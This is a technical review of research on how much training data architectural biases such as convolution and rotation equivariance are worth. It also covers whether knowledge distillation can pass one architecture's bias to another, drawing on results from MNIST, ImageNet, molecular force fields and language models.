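*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) proves that the amount of training data that convolution is worth can grow without limit as the input gets longer. In the paper's task, each input is a list of 2d random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the label depends on whether the sum of the squares of the first d numbers is greater than that of the last d. A fully connected network needs at least on the order of d² examples to get below a certain fixed error. A suitable two-layer convolutional network reaches error ε with probability 1 − δ after at most on the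 order of (1/ε)(log 1/ε + log 1/δ) examples, regardless of d.

A fully connected network can compute the same function as a convolutional one, so the proof has to take training into account. It assumes that applying the same rotation to all training and test inputs doesn't change the network's predictions. This holds for fully connected networks of any depth and width trained by SGD, if the first layer's initial weights are drawn from a single Gaussian and any weight penalty is L2.

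In a simpler task, each input is a list of d numbers, all zero except one, which is 1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that number. If rotating all the inputs together doesn't change a learner's predictions, the learner can compare a new input with the training inputs only through their inner products. When the new input's non-zero number is in a position where every training input has a zero, all these products are zero and the learner has to guess. With fewer than d/2 training examples, this happens at least half the time, so the error is at least 25%.

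In the main task, the random inputs have the same distribution after any rotation, so the learner must pick out the right rule from all its rotated versions. Specifying a rotation takes on the order of d² numbers, and a yes/no label provides at most one bit, which is why the learner needs on the order of d² training examples.

Adam and AdaGrad, two popular optimizers that adjust the step size separately for each weight, don't satisfy the rotation condition. For them, Li and colleagues prove a smaller gap on a task where the input is a row of d pixels and the network has to distinguish two adjacent bright pixels from two bright pixels with one dark pixel between them. A fully connected network needs at least d/10 examples to get its error down to 1/4, while the number a convolutional network needs again does not depend on d.

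The bounds for convolutional networks assume that training finds the weights that fit the data best. In the main task, gradient descent on the second layer is enough to find them. With ordinary training, convolutional networks also did consistently better than fully connected ones at identifying which of two colour channels in an image had the larger sum of squares, both on random noise and on CIFAR-10 photographs. *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (2024) adds to the comparison locally connected networks, which have locality but no weight sharing. This makes it possible to estimate separately how much training data each part of convolution saves.

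### Symmetry in physical tasks

Many physical problems have a known symmetry. For example, when a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A network f is equivariant to rotations if f(g·x) = g·f(x) holds exactly for every input x and rotation g. Other networks have to learn the symmetry from examples.

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared a standard transformer with one that is equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections. The networks received the positions of falling and colliding solid objects at two moments and predicted their positions at the next. The computing budget was fixed, while the number of distinct training tokens (triangles on the objects' surfaces) ranged from 2 million to 200 billion. The equivariant transformer did better at every training-set size, and its lead widened as the training set shrank. No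 standard formula fitted the relationship between training-set size and performance well, so the experiment gives no single figure for how much data equivariance is worth.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found clean power laws. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules to predict the energy of each molecule and the forces on its atoms. One kind had no built-in rotation symmetry, and the other three represented geometry in increasingly elaborate ways. The growth columns below, calculated from the exponents, show how many times larger the data or compute factor becomes when the network with the symmetry gets ten times as much data or compute.

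| Network | Data exponent | Growth of data factor | Compute exponent | Growth of compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No built-in symmetry | 0.31 | 1 | 0.142 | 1 |
| EGNN | 0.39 | 1.8 | 0.173 | 1.7 |
| GemNet-OC | 0.50 | 4.1 | 0.255 | 6.2 |
| eSEN | 0.75 | 26 | 0.403 | 69 |

If eSEN's bias is worth a 10-fold increase in training data at some training set size, it is worth about a 260-fold increase at ten times that size. The bias therefore becomes more valuable as the training set grows, contrary to the expectation that enough data will make a built-in bias unnecessary.

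The whole effect can't be credited to symmetry, because the networks also differ in how many atoms they model jointly and in how deep they can usefully be. In a cleaner comparison, raising the order of eSEN's geometric features from 2 to 4 steepened the compute curve. Both versions have the same rotation symmetry, so the improvement came from a richer representation of geometry. All the models had to fit on one graphics processor, and nobody knows how far the straight lines continue.

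### Saving data and saving compute

A bias that saves data does not have to save computation at the same rate. In a second experiment, with practically unlimited data, Brehmer and colleagues varied the computing budget C from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The best loss at each budget was about

standard transformer: 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant transformer: 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant transformer's loss was about half the non-equivariant transformer's at every compute budget, and their scaling exponents were the same within the margin of error. With an exponent of 0.268, the non-equivariant transformer would need about 13 times as much compute (2^(1/0.268)) to halve its loss and match the equivariant one.

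Much of that saving could disappear in practice. Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, but two models with the same count could differ up to tenfold in training time, and their equivariant transformer used the hardware less efficiently. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also measured hours on identical processors, and the networks with more elaborate geometry had steeper curves by that measure too.

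The two transformers have nearly equal compute exponents but respond very differently to extra weights and extra data. Computation is proportional to the number of weights N times the number of training tokens D. If the loss falls as N^−α when size is the bottleneck and as D^−β when data are, the best loss for a given compute budget falls with the exponent αβ/(α + β). For the standard transformer, α was 0.909 and β was 0.379, while for the equivariant one they were 0.348 and 0.734. The equivariant transformer gained more from extra data and less from extra weights, and these differences nearly cancelled in the compute exponent. In the molecule experiment, both exponents rose together, so the compute advantage grew. The two experiments differ too much in their tasks and networks to show which pattern is typical.

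A third comparison, *Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models* (2025), found that a plain transformer had eight times higher loss than an equivariant network at high computing budgets, but the paper had too little data to fit a reliable curve for the transformer.

### Convolution and attention as data grow

Whether a convolutional network or a vision transformer does better on photographs can depend on the amount of training data. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, trained both kinds of network on subsets of 303 million labelled images. The convolutional ResNet-50 did much better than a vision transformer that used similar computation when both were trained on 9 million images, but the transformer did better with 90 million or more. When data were plentiful, transformers also needed only a quarter to half as much computation to reach the same performance.

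Later work improved the results of convolutional networks without changing the basic architecture. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained a newer family of these networks on about 4 billion images. Their best model reached 90.4% on ImageNet after roughly 110,000 processor hours of pretraining. They estimate that one published vision transformer would take 120,000 hours to reach 90.2%, and a larger one 280,000 hours to reach 90.45%. They argue that many studies had compared transformers with weak, older convolutional networks.

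When training data is limited, how much data convolution is worth depends on how well researchers have learned to train the alternative. *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations* (2021) tested vision transformers with sharpness-aware minimization, an optimizer that favours weights whose neighbours also have low loss. With ordinary training, the accuracy of vision transformers fell much faster than that of ResNets as the training set shrank. With sharpness-aware minimization, a vision transformer matched a ResNet-152 even on half of ImageNet, about 640,000 images.

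Recent studies in other fields give mixed evidence on whether more data makes up for differences in architecture. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) found that architectures trained on few images differed clearly in how well they predicted brain activity, and that the differences narrowed with more images. But in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026), transformers trained without labels overtook comparable convolutional networks only when the models became very large, and increasing the amount of data did not have the same effect.

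### How augmentation changes the price

If a symmetry is known, an experimenter can also teach it to the network by adding transformed copies of the training examples. *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022) measures the value of these copies in the same way as that of an architectural bias, by counting the additional real examples that would give the same improvement.

Data augmentation can give a network almost all the data efficiency it would get from an architectural bias, but it takes more computation. In the experiment with colliding objects, the standard transformer became as data-efficient as the equivariant one when it trained for thousands of passes on randomly transformed copies of the examples. With a single pass over a huge dataset, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant transformer still did better.

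Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the same limit with molecules. When they trained on 1% of the data for 100 passes, the network with no built-in symmetry overfitted without augmentation. Augmentation returned it to the curve it had followed on fresh data but did not make that curve steeper, and eSEN's lead kept growing. They also found that adding five rotated copies of every example to the objective slightly improved the data exponent but left the compute exponent unchanged, while requiring six times the computation per example.

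Some designers have decided that augmentation is the better choice. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes a move away from built-in equivariance in large generative models, most notably between AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3, which predict protein structures. It notes that these models are transformers and that their tasks involve only a few kinds of symmetry, which transformers learn efficiently.

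### When no amount of data is enough

A data equivalent exists only if the learner without the bias can reach the same error. That learner's error may level off at a higher value, for example because its network is too small. If its error after m examples is 0.02 + b·m^−β, no number of examples will bring it down to 1%. There is also no data equivalent when ordinary training practically never finds the rule, as with transformers learning PARITY on long strings.

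When the training data fit more than one rule, adding more of the same data may never close the gap on a test set that distinguishes the rules. The extra examples might change which rule the network learns, but they contain no evidence about which one is right. A handful of examples that do distinguish the rules could close the gap.

### Overturning a preference

We can measure the strength of a model's preference for a feature by how many contradicting examples it takes to overcome it. Lovering and colleagues, for example, looked for the smallest share of such examples that made a model stop relying on a spurious feature.

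*Learning Which Features Matter* applied this to RoBERTa models pretrained on different amounts of text. Each of its 20 tasks paired a grammatical feature, such as whether the main verb ends in "ing", with a superficial one, such as whether the sentence contains "the". The researchers replaced 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the ambiguous training set with sentences that fit only the grammatical rule. They left out models that could not learn one of the features on its own, because that failure would not show which feature the model preferred.

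| Pretraining text | Share at which the grammatical rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | Switch still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words | Already partway at 0% |

In a training set of 10,000 sentences, 0.1% is ten sentences, so increasing pretraining from 100 million to 1 billion words reduced the number of disambiguating examples needed by at most about 90. Ordinary text is an inefficient way to correct a preference if the experimenter knows the desired rule and can write examples of it.

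The amount of contrary evidence needed also depends on which two features are paired. Most models did not rely on sentence length even without contrary evidence, but they kept using a rule about capital letters. When that rule was paired with irregular past-tense verbs, the model with the most pretraining needed ten contrary sentences in 10,000, while those pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed a hundred. These models were all transformers, although not all of the same size, so the table mainly measures a preference acquired in pretraining. Measuring the effect of architecture would require the same test on two architectures with the same pretraining.

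### Ordinary text saved by formal languages

Training on artificial strings before ordinary text can also save data. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) call this pre-pretraining in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*. Their best strings used many types of brackets, with every opening bracket eventually closed but pairs allowed to cross, as in "([)]". They define the marginal rate of substitution as the amount of ordinary training saved divided by the artificial training added. If 500 steps on brackets followed by 6,000 on text give the same loss as 10,000 on text alone, the rate is 4,000/500 = 8.

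A model with a billion parameters reached the same loss when trained on 1.10 billion tokens, including about 30 million of brackets, as when trained on 1.63 billion tokens of text. That is 33% fewer tokens, or about 17 fewer for each token of brackets. This rate can't be extended to larger amounts of brackets, because beyond a certain point adding more made the model worse.

This figure measures how much training data an acquired bias is worth. Both models had the same transformer architecture and differed only in their weights at the start of training on text. Hu and colleagues also found that the attention heads that mattered most for brackets remained important after training on text.

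Researchers disagree about whether the saving survives at scale. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) report in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* that synthetic pre-pretraining saved at least 21 billion tokens for a model with 3 billion parameters, judged by scores on standard tests. The gains accompanied better recall of distant text rather than better grammar, so even a real saving may not come from the bias researchers meant to instil.

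In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) measured loss and were more sceptical. They reproduced a 5.4% improvement in perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) from another kind of artificial data, but the improvement disappeared when the models trained with and without that data both started with smaller random token embeddings. With better starting weights for every model, adding artificial data on top of the text still helped at 50 and 100 million tokens of text, but not at 1 billion. When the artificial data had to share a fixed computing budget with the text, it never lowered the loss, even when the alternative was to train again on the same 100 million tokens of text.

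Stern and colleagues also found that models gradually lost what they had learned from the artificial data once training on text began. Later training can't erase an architecture, so an acquired bias and a built-in one that are worth the same amount of data at one training set size may be worth very different amounts at another.

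## Can distillation pass one architecture's bias to another?

A network can also acquire a bias by learning from another network that has it. In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to match the probabilities that a teacher network gives to every possible answer. The ordinary label for a handwritten 7 gives only the correct class, but the teacher's probabilities might also show that the picture looks a little like a 1 and hardly at all like an 8.

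A network computes its probabilities from scores, one for each class. If the scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ is normally 1. If the teacher's scores for 7, 1 and 8 are 10, 5 and 0, the probabilities are 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005%, so they add little to the label. At a temperature of 5 they become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, and the teacher's ranking of the wrong answers has much more influence. The student minimizes

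−Σᵢ pᵢ(teacher) · log pᵢ(student)

averaged over the training inputs. Many users add the ordinary loss on the true labels. Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020), in *Transferring Inductive Biases Through Knowledge Distillation*, left it out, so their students learned only from the teacher.

Abnar and colleagues used distillation to test whether an architecture's bias can pass to a network with a different architecture. Suppose the teacher generalizes well to unusual inputs and the student's architecture, trained without a teacher, does not. If the student generalizes more like the teacher after distillation on ordinary inputs, then the teacher's outputs on those inputs carried some effect of its bias. The researchers ran each condition four times.

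### From LSTMs to transformers

The first task was subject-verb agreement, a common test of hierarchical rules. After "The keys to the cabinet", the network has to choose "are" and ignore the misleading noun "cabinet". The dataset had about 121,000 training sentences and a million test sentences.

Abnar and colleagues built two intermediate models to see which features of the LSTM help. One is a transformer whose positions receive information only from earlier words. The other also uses the same weights in every layer, much as an LSTM applies the same operation at every step. The column for hard sentences averages accuracy over groups of sentences with different numbers of misleading nouns, and the other columns cover all sentences.

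| Student | Alone, hard sentences | Alone | Teacher of its own kind | LSTM teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 71.7% | 95.4% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| Transformer, earlier words only | 74.2% | 96.4% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
| The same, with shared weights | 80.6% | 96.9% | 96.9% | 97.5% |
| LSTM | 92.8% | 97.7% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

Accuracy rose with each feature borrowed from the LSTM, and all three transformers did better with LSTM teachers than with teachers of their own kind. Students that already shared part of the LSTM's design took on more of its behaviour, and the standard transformer benefited least. Replacing a same-kind teacher with an LSTM closed about a fifth of the standard transformer's remaining gap to the LSTM, compared with about two thirds and nearly three quarters for the two intermediate models.

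A second version of the experiment, in which the networks predicted the next word, gives some evidence that an LSTM teacher does not help simply because it is more accurate. A transformer trained alone had a perplexity of 57.5 (lower is better) and chose the right verb form in 91.9% of cases, again averaged over the groups. A small LSTM was a slightly worse language model, with a perplexity of 58.1. The transformer it taught had a perplexity of 59.1, worse than either, but chose the right verb form in 93.2% of cases.

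The result did not hold for a smaller transformer, which scored highest without a teacher, at 92.6%. It scored between 92.0% and 92.3% with LSTM teachers and 91.3% with a teacher of its own kind.

### Shifted and scaled digits

The second test used fully connected and convolutional networks. Teachers and students trained only on ordinary MNIST digits, then classified digits that the experimenters had shifted or scaled.

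| Network | Teacher | Ordinary digits | Scaled digits | Shifted digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | None | 98.5% | 79.4% | 37.3% |
| Fully connected | Fully connected | 98.5% | 83.9% | 39.5% |
| Fully connected | Convolutional | 98.8% | 90.4% | 51.0% |
| Convolutional | None | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.1% |
| Convolutional | Fully connected | 99.0% | 95.5% | 97.6% |

The second row, with a fully connected teacher, is the control. Soft labels, which give some probability to the wrong classes, can improve a network whatever their source, because they discourage overconfidence. A fully connected teacher provides soft labels without any convolutional bias, so only the gain beyond the second row is evidence of transfer. That gain is 11.5 points on shifted digits. On scaled digits it is 6.5 points, because the convolutional teacher added 11 and the fully connected teacher added 4.5.

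The control is imperfect because the convolutional teacher is also slightly more accurate on ordinary digits. Its soft labels may be better for that reason alone.

Soft labels also affect calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. On scaled digits, the average mismatch was 17.5 percentage points for fully connected networks and 6.0 for convolutional ones. Convolutional teachers improved their students' calibration on all three test sets. In the agreement task, transformers became better calibrated with LSTM teachers but not significantly so with transformer teachers, so smoothing probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

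Abnar and colleagues also compared the networks' internal representations. For each network, they measured the similarity between its representations of each pair of images, then compared these similarities across networks. Fully connected students of convolutional teachers became more like convolutional networks, but convolutional students did not become more like their fully connected teachers. They repeated the comparison at successive stages of training to trace a path for each network. A student's path resembled that of its convolutional teacher, although the student received only the finished teacher's outputs. The evidence for these similarities comes mostly from visual inspection of two-dimensional maps of the networks.

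Distillation also made students more alike. Two fully connected networks with the same initial weights but different seeds ended in separate basins when they trained without a teacher. With a shared teacher, they ended in the same basin or close to it, even if that teacher was fully connected. Less variation between students is therefore not evidence that a convolutional bias has passed to them.

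### Why most of the gap remains

On shifted digits, the convolutional teacher closed only about a fifth of the gap between a student of a fully connected teacher and a convolutional network. The student never trained on a shifted digit, but *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses linear models to explain how a teacher can affect a student's outputs on kinds of input missing from its training. If each input has m numbers, matching the teacher's scores on m + 1 suitably independent examples determines all the student's weights, so the student agrees with the teacher on every possible input.

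They found a weaker version of this effect in convolutional networks. A teacher trained on photographs with altered colours gave the same answer for a photograph and a recoloured copy 92.5% of the time. A student that never trained on altered colours did so 71.3% of the time when trained alone and 82.1% after distillation from this teacher. The student's figure was much lower when the teacher had not trained on altered colours either, and soft labels made without any teacher raised it only marginally.

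Shifted digits are harder to handle because MNIST digits are centred. Some pixels near the edge are blank in every training image, and many more are blank in nearly all of them. As in the one-image experiment, the loss never changes the weights for pixels that are always blank, whatever the teacher outputs. When a digit moves into that area, a fully connected network therefore processes it partly with random initial weights, while a convolutional network uses the same filters there as in the centre.

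This also explains the last row of the table, where convolutional students scored 97.6% on shifted digits even though their teachers fail on them. The students matched their teachers on centred digits, but their own architecture determined how they handled other inputs.

Training on shifted images labelled by the teacher would remove this obstacle, but probably not close the whole gap. In *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016) used an ensemble of 16 convolutional networks with 93.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the teacher. They trained students to match the teacher's scores on randomly cropped, mirrored and recoloured images. The best fully connected student reached 74.3% accuracy, while a student with a single convolutional layer and the same number of weights reached 87.7%.

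Capacity may explain part of that difference, because no student had more than 31.6 million weights. A convolutional layer with 64 filters turns the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image into 65,536 outputs, so a fully connected copy of that one layer needs about 200 million weights.

A student may fail to match its teacher even when its architecture allows an exact match. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, a small ResNet. The two agreed on only 79% of the images used for distillation after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000 passes. The researchers then started students from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Agreement was nearly perfect when the teacher's weights made up 37.5% of the mixture, but at 25% or less, training ended in a different basin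 of the loss surface. A failed transfer therefore doesn't prove that the student's architecture cannot represent the teacher's solution.

More varied training images give the student more information about the teacher's function, but they also make the teacher harder to match. With a combination of rotations, vertical flips and colour changes, a student agreed with a teacher with the same architecture on only about 60% of its training images.

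Stanton and colleagues also show why a student's agreement with its teacher should be compared with a control. Students of a separately trained teacher often agreed with the original teacher almost as much as its own students did, because accurate networks give many of the same answers. Abnar and colleagues report that students' errors overlapped more with their teachers' errors after distillation, but part of that overlap could have the same cause.

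Students that match their teachers more closely don't always perform better. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that, on small image datasets, students that matched their teachers more closely gained more from distillation, though none matched perfectly. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between how closely a student matched its teacher and how well it performed.

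### A copied solution or a new preference?

Distillation teaches the student the teacher's solution to one task. The student may then generalize like the teacher on that task without acquiring the inductive bias that led the teacher to that solution.

A direct test would train the distilled student further, without the teacher, on new, ambiguous data and compare it with a student whose teacher had the same architecture as the student. If the first student more often chose the rule that its teacher's architecture prefers, its weights would now carry a bias, as initial weights optimized by meta-learning can. Abnar and colleagues did not take this step. Their experiments show that some effects of a bias can pass between architectures, which is how they usually describe the result, but not that the bias itself does.

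### Convolutional teachers for vision transformers

The best evidence that a teacher's architecture matters apart from its accuracy comes from Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*. They trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with different teachers. Without a teacher, the transformer reached 81.8% accuracy.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
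|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Convolutional, smallest | 80.0% | 82.7% |
| Convolutional, small | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| Convolutional, largest | 82.9% | 83.1% |

A convolutional teacher with almost the same accuracy as the transformer teacher raised the student's accuracy by 0.8 points more, and even a clearly less accurate convolutional teacher produced a better student than the transformer did.

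These students learned from the teacher's single most likely class as well as the true label. In a related comparison with the largest convolutional teacher, such hard labels gave 83.0% accuracy, while ordinary soft labels gave 81.8%, no better than having no teacher. The way the teacher ranks wrong answers therefore can't explain the gain. Touvron and colleagues point out that a random crop may remove the cat from a picture labelled "cat", and that the teacher's label depends on what remains.

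A convolutional teacher may also help because it makes different mistakes from the student, whatever the teacher's bias. The convolutional teacher and a transformer trained alone classified 13.3% of test images differently. The distilled student differed from the teacher on 10.2% and from the transformer on 10.7%, so it was about equally close to both. Touvron and colleagues think the student probably inherits a convolutional bias, but say the question is difficult to answer formally. ImageNet accuracy can't show whether it does, because the test photographs resemble the training set.

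Transfer in the other direction seems weaker. Ojha and colleagues tested a convolutional student, whose shape-bias score was about 0.21, on the conflicting-cue images. A convolutional teacher trained on repainted photographs, with a score of 0.81, made the student rely more on shape, but a vision transformer teacher with a score of 0.615 had little effect. *Transferring Visual Explanations* (2026) compared 12 pairs of architectures and likewise concluded that the student's capacity and structure are the main limits on what it learns from the teacher.

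### Matching internal representations

Output probabilities may leave out much of what an architecture contributes. Choi, Park and Cho (2026), in *Grid-Preserving Knowledge Distillation*, argue that a convolutional bias lies in how features are arranged over the image, which a single list of class probabilities doesn't contain. They trained vision transformers to match a convolutional teacher's internal features position by position. On CIFAR-100, this raised a small transformer's accuracy from 65.1% to 82.4%, above the teacher's 70.4%. Shuffling the positions in the teacher's features eliminated the gain, although the features contained the same information. The gain therefore depends on matching positions, but the student might still use them without acquiring a general preference for local patterns.

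Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024), in *Training the Untrainable*, tried to separate an architecture's contribution from what a trained teacher knows. Their method, called guidance, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

L = L_task + Σ (1 − CKA(target layer, guide layer))

The sum covers pairs of corresponding layers. CKA, or centered kernel alignment, is 1 if two layers represent the same inputs as similar, and 0 if their patterns of similarity are unrelated. The guide's weights never change and can be random. Any specific help from an untrained guide must come from its architecture and initial weights.

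The table gives averages over five seeds. ImageNet scores count an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's top five.

| Target and task | Guide | Alone | Trained guide | Untrained guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep fully connected, ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 1.7% | 7.5% | 13.1% |
| Wide fully connected, ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 34.1% | 43.0% | 39.5% |
| ResNet-50 without residual connections, ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 70.0% | 78.9% | 68.2% |
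| Recurrent, copying a sequence | Transformer | 14.4% | 23.3% | 42.6% |
| Transformer, PARITY | Recurrent | 72.0% | 78.5% | 70.4% |
| Recurrent, predicting text (perplexity) | Transformer | 69.2 | 40.0 | 59.6 |

Untrained guides helped in four of the six cases, and in two of those they helped more than trained ones. For PARITY and the network without residual connections, only a trained guide helped, so the transferred information came from training.

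The main experiments don't include an untrained guide of the target's own architecture, so some of the benefit could come from the penalty reducing overfitting in general. A comparison of errors suggests that guidance does more than reduce overfitting. Subramaniam and colleagues guided one fully connected network with a ResNet and another with a vision transformer. After correcting for accuracy, the errors of the two guided networks overlapped about as much as those of their guides.

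The absolute scores were often still poor. The deep fully connected network reached 13.1%, compared with 89.2% for a trained ResNet-18. The researchers stopped training the networks before their performance leveled off.

In another experiment, the deep fully connected network trained with the guide for only the first 150 steps. It still avoided the overfitting it showed when trained alone. This is closer to a transferred preference, because the weights kept affecting learning after the guide was removed. The result resembles the earlier experiment in which fully connected networks did better when they started with weights copied from an untrained convolutional network. But training continued on the same task, so the result doesn't show that the preference would carry over to new data.

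### From transformers to recurrent models

Recent work distills large transformers into recurrent models mainly to save memory and computing time. A transformer keeps information about every earlier word, while a recurrent model compresses it into a state of fixed size. In attention, each word i has a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ, and the output at word i is

Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ), for j from 1 to i

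Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention to Mamba*, first train a small function φ so that φ(q)·φ(k) approximates exp(q·k). The sum in the numerator then becomes φ(qᵢ)ᵀSᵢ, where

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ + φ(kᵢ)vᵢᵀ

The table of numbers S stays the same size however long the text is, so the layer now works as a recurrent network. In the second stage, this layer supplies the starting weights for a version of Mamba, and training continues using the teacher. A student distilled from a one-billion-parameter Pythia transformer reached a perplexity of 14.01, close to the teacher's 13.86, but did worse on some tasks that require recalling details from the input.

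This is a weaker test of transfer through outputs than that of Abnar and colleagues, because the student also inherits many of the teacher's weights. Moudgil and colleagues note that distilling a transformer into Mamba without such preparation often fails to preserve the teacher's performance. *Data Efficient Any Transformer-to-Mamba Distillation via Attention Bridge* (2025) also uses more than the teacher's outputs, by matching parts of the Mamba student to the teacher's keys and queries.

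Recall seems to be the hardest ability to transfer. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) attributes this to the fixed size of the student's recurrent state and keeps some of the teacher's attention layers. With this kind of mixed student, *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) matched the teachers' retrieval of information from texts of up to 32,000 tokens, while the best of six earlier methods kept 68% of it. Such students may keep the ability largely because they keep part of the teacher's architecture. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026), a student that kept the 20 attention heads most important for retrieval lost little when its recurrent state shrank from 64 to 8 dimensions, and its retrieval got worse only at 4.

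A fixed state may be less of an obstacle than these designs suggest. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) found that larger states help, but that recurrent models trained with a focus on recall matched ordinarily trained transformers on long-distance recall without a larger state. Part of the difference in recall is therefore a bias of ordinary training rather than a limit on what the recurrent architecture can represent.

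## Is the measured preference really due to the architecture?

If an LSTM and a transformer learn different rules in an experiment, the cause may be the architecture, but it may also be the number of weights, the learning rate, the way each network receives information about position, or the initial weights.

The networks that Kharitonov and Chaabouni compared were trained with the same settings but differed in size. They all had an embedding size of 16. In the LSTM, this is only the size of the input, and the internal state has 512 numbers. In the transformer, it is also the size of the vector for each position throughout the network. The published sizes imply that one layer of the LSTM's encoder has about 1.1 million weights, while one layer of the transformer's encoder has about 17,000.

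The networks also received information about position in different ways. The convolutional network learned a separate vector for each position, the transformer used fixed wave patterns, and the LSTM had only the order in which it read the symbols. A learned vector for the fifth position should make it easy to follow the rule "write the fifth symbol". The convolutional network's preference for that rule may therefore come from the position vectors rather than from convolution.

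### Does dropout explain the disagreement about LSTMs?

In 2020, McCoy and colleagues found that LSTMs follow the linear rule on English questions, while Kharitonov and Chaabouni found a hierarchical preference on strings of nested symbols. Kharitonov and Chaabouni attributed the conflict to dropout, since they used a dropout probability of 0.5 and McCoy and colleagues used 0.1.

The study's evidence comes from training with three dropout probabilities on the nested strings. Each cell of the table gives the code length in nats for the hierarchical rule, then for the linear rule. The values for dropout probability 0.5 are a quarter of those in the study's main results, apparently because they were averaged differently.

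| Network | No dropout | Dropout 0.2 | Dropout 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 16.4 / 17.7 | 11.1 / 19.9 | 7.8 / 15.5 |
| LSTM with attention | 31.1 / 28.6 | 10.6 / 17.6 | 6.6 / 14.3 |
| Convolutional | 68.5 / 0.4 | 99.4 / 1.2 | 50.7 / 0.0 |
| Transformer | 4.0 / 8.6 | 0.1 / 13.1 | 1.2 / 8.8 |

Removing dropout eliminated both LSTMs' hierarchical preference but did not produce a significant linear one, and no run without dropout followed either rule perfectly. Kharitonov and Chaabouni didn't test a dropout rate of 0.1, and at 0.2 the LSTM without attention still significantly favoured the hierarchical rule. Dropout may explain part of the disagreement, but these results don't reproduce the linear preference that dropout is supposed to explain.

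Only 3 of 136 settings reversed a preference, but those settings varied only the size of the networks, so this finding doesn't contradict the dropout explanation. Dropout had a larger effect on LSTMs in the other three tasks. With no dropout, the LSTM without attention preferred memorizing to counting, and adding to multiplying. The LSTM with attention preferred memorizing to composing in the "thrice" task. A dropout of 0.5 reversed all three preferences. Convolutional networks and transformers kept the same preference in every task at every dropout probability.

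The count of reversals also leaves out some large changes. In the "thrice" task, no LSTM composed perfectly with an embedding size of 16, but 95% did with 64. This doesn't count as a reversal because neither type of LSTM significantly preferred memorizing at 16. But it removes most of the difference between LSTMs and convolutional networks, 75% of which composed perfectly at 16 and all of which did at 64.

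The two tasks may not test the same preference. In "aaaabaaaa", the middle symbol is also the one that occurs only once. A network could write the rarer symbol, or the only symbol if all are the same, and match the supposedly hierarchical rule on every training and test string without using order. No such shortcut identifies the main auxiliary of an English sentence. Training also differed. McCoy and colleagues trained on a large set of generated sentences with early stopping, while Kharitonov and Chaabouni made 3,000 passes through four strings. Training the same LSTMs on the English questions with dropout probabilities from 0 to 0.5 would test the dropout explanation directly.

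### When there is no single architecture effect

Kharitonov and Chaabouni's counting task shows how architecture and dropout can interact. The table gives the percentage of runs that counted perfectly after training on one example of length 40.

| Network | No dropout | Dropout 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Transformer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 0% | 50% | 25% |

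Replacing the transformer with the LSTM changes the result by 100 points with dropout but not at all without it, so the average effect of 50 points describes neither case.

Analysis of variance divides each result into four parts:

result = overall average + architecture + dropout + interaction

The overall average is 25. The LSTM adds 25 and the transformer subtracts 25, while a dropout of 0.5 adds 25 and no dropout subtracts 25. This gives 75 for the LSTM with dropout, so the interaction accounts for the remaining 25. The architecture, dropout and interaction terms have the same size in every cell, so each explains a third of the variance between cells.

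These shares depend on the dropout probabilities the experimenter chose. With probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, the LSTM counts in 95% and 100% of runs respectively, and the transformer counts in none, so architecture explains more than 99% of the variance. A statement such as "architecture explains a third of the variance" therefore needs to include the range of the other settings.

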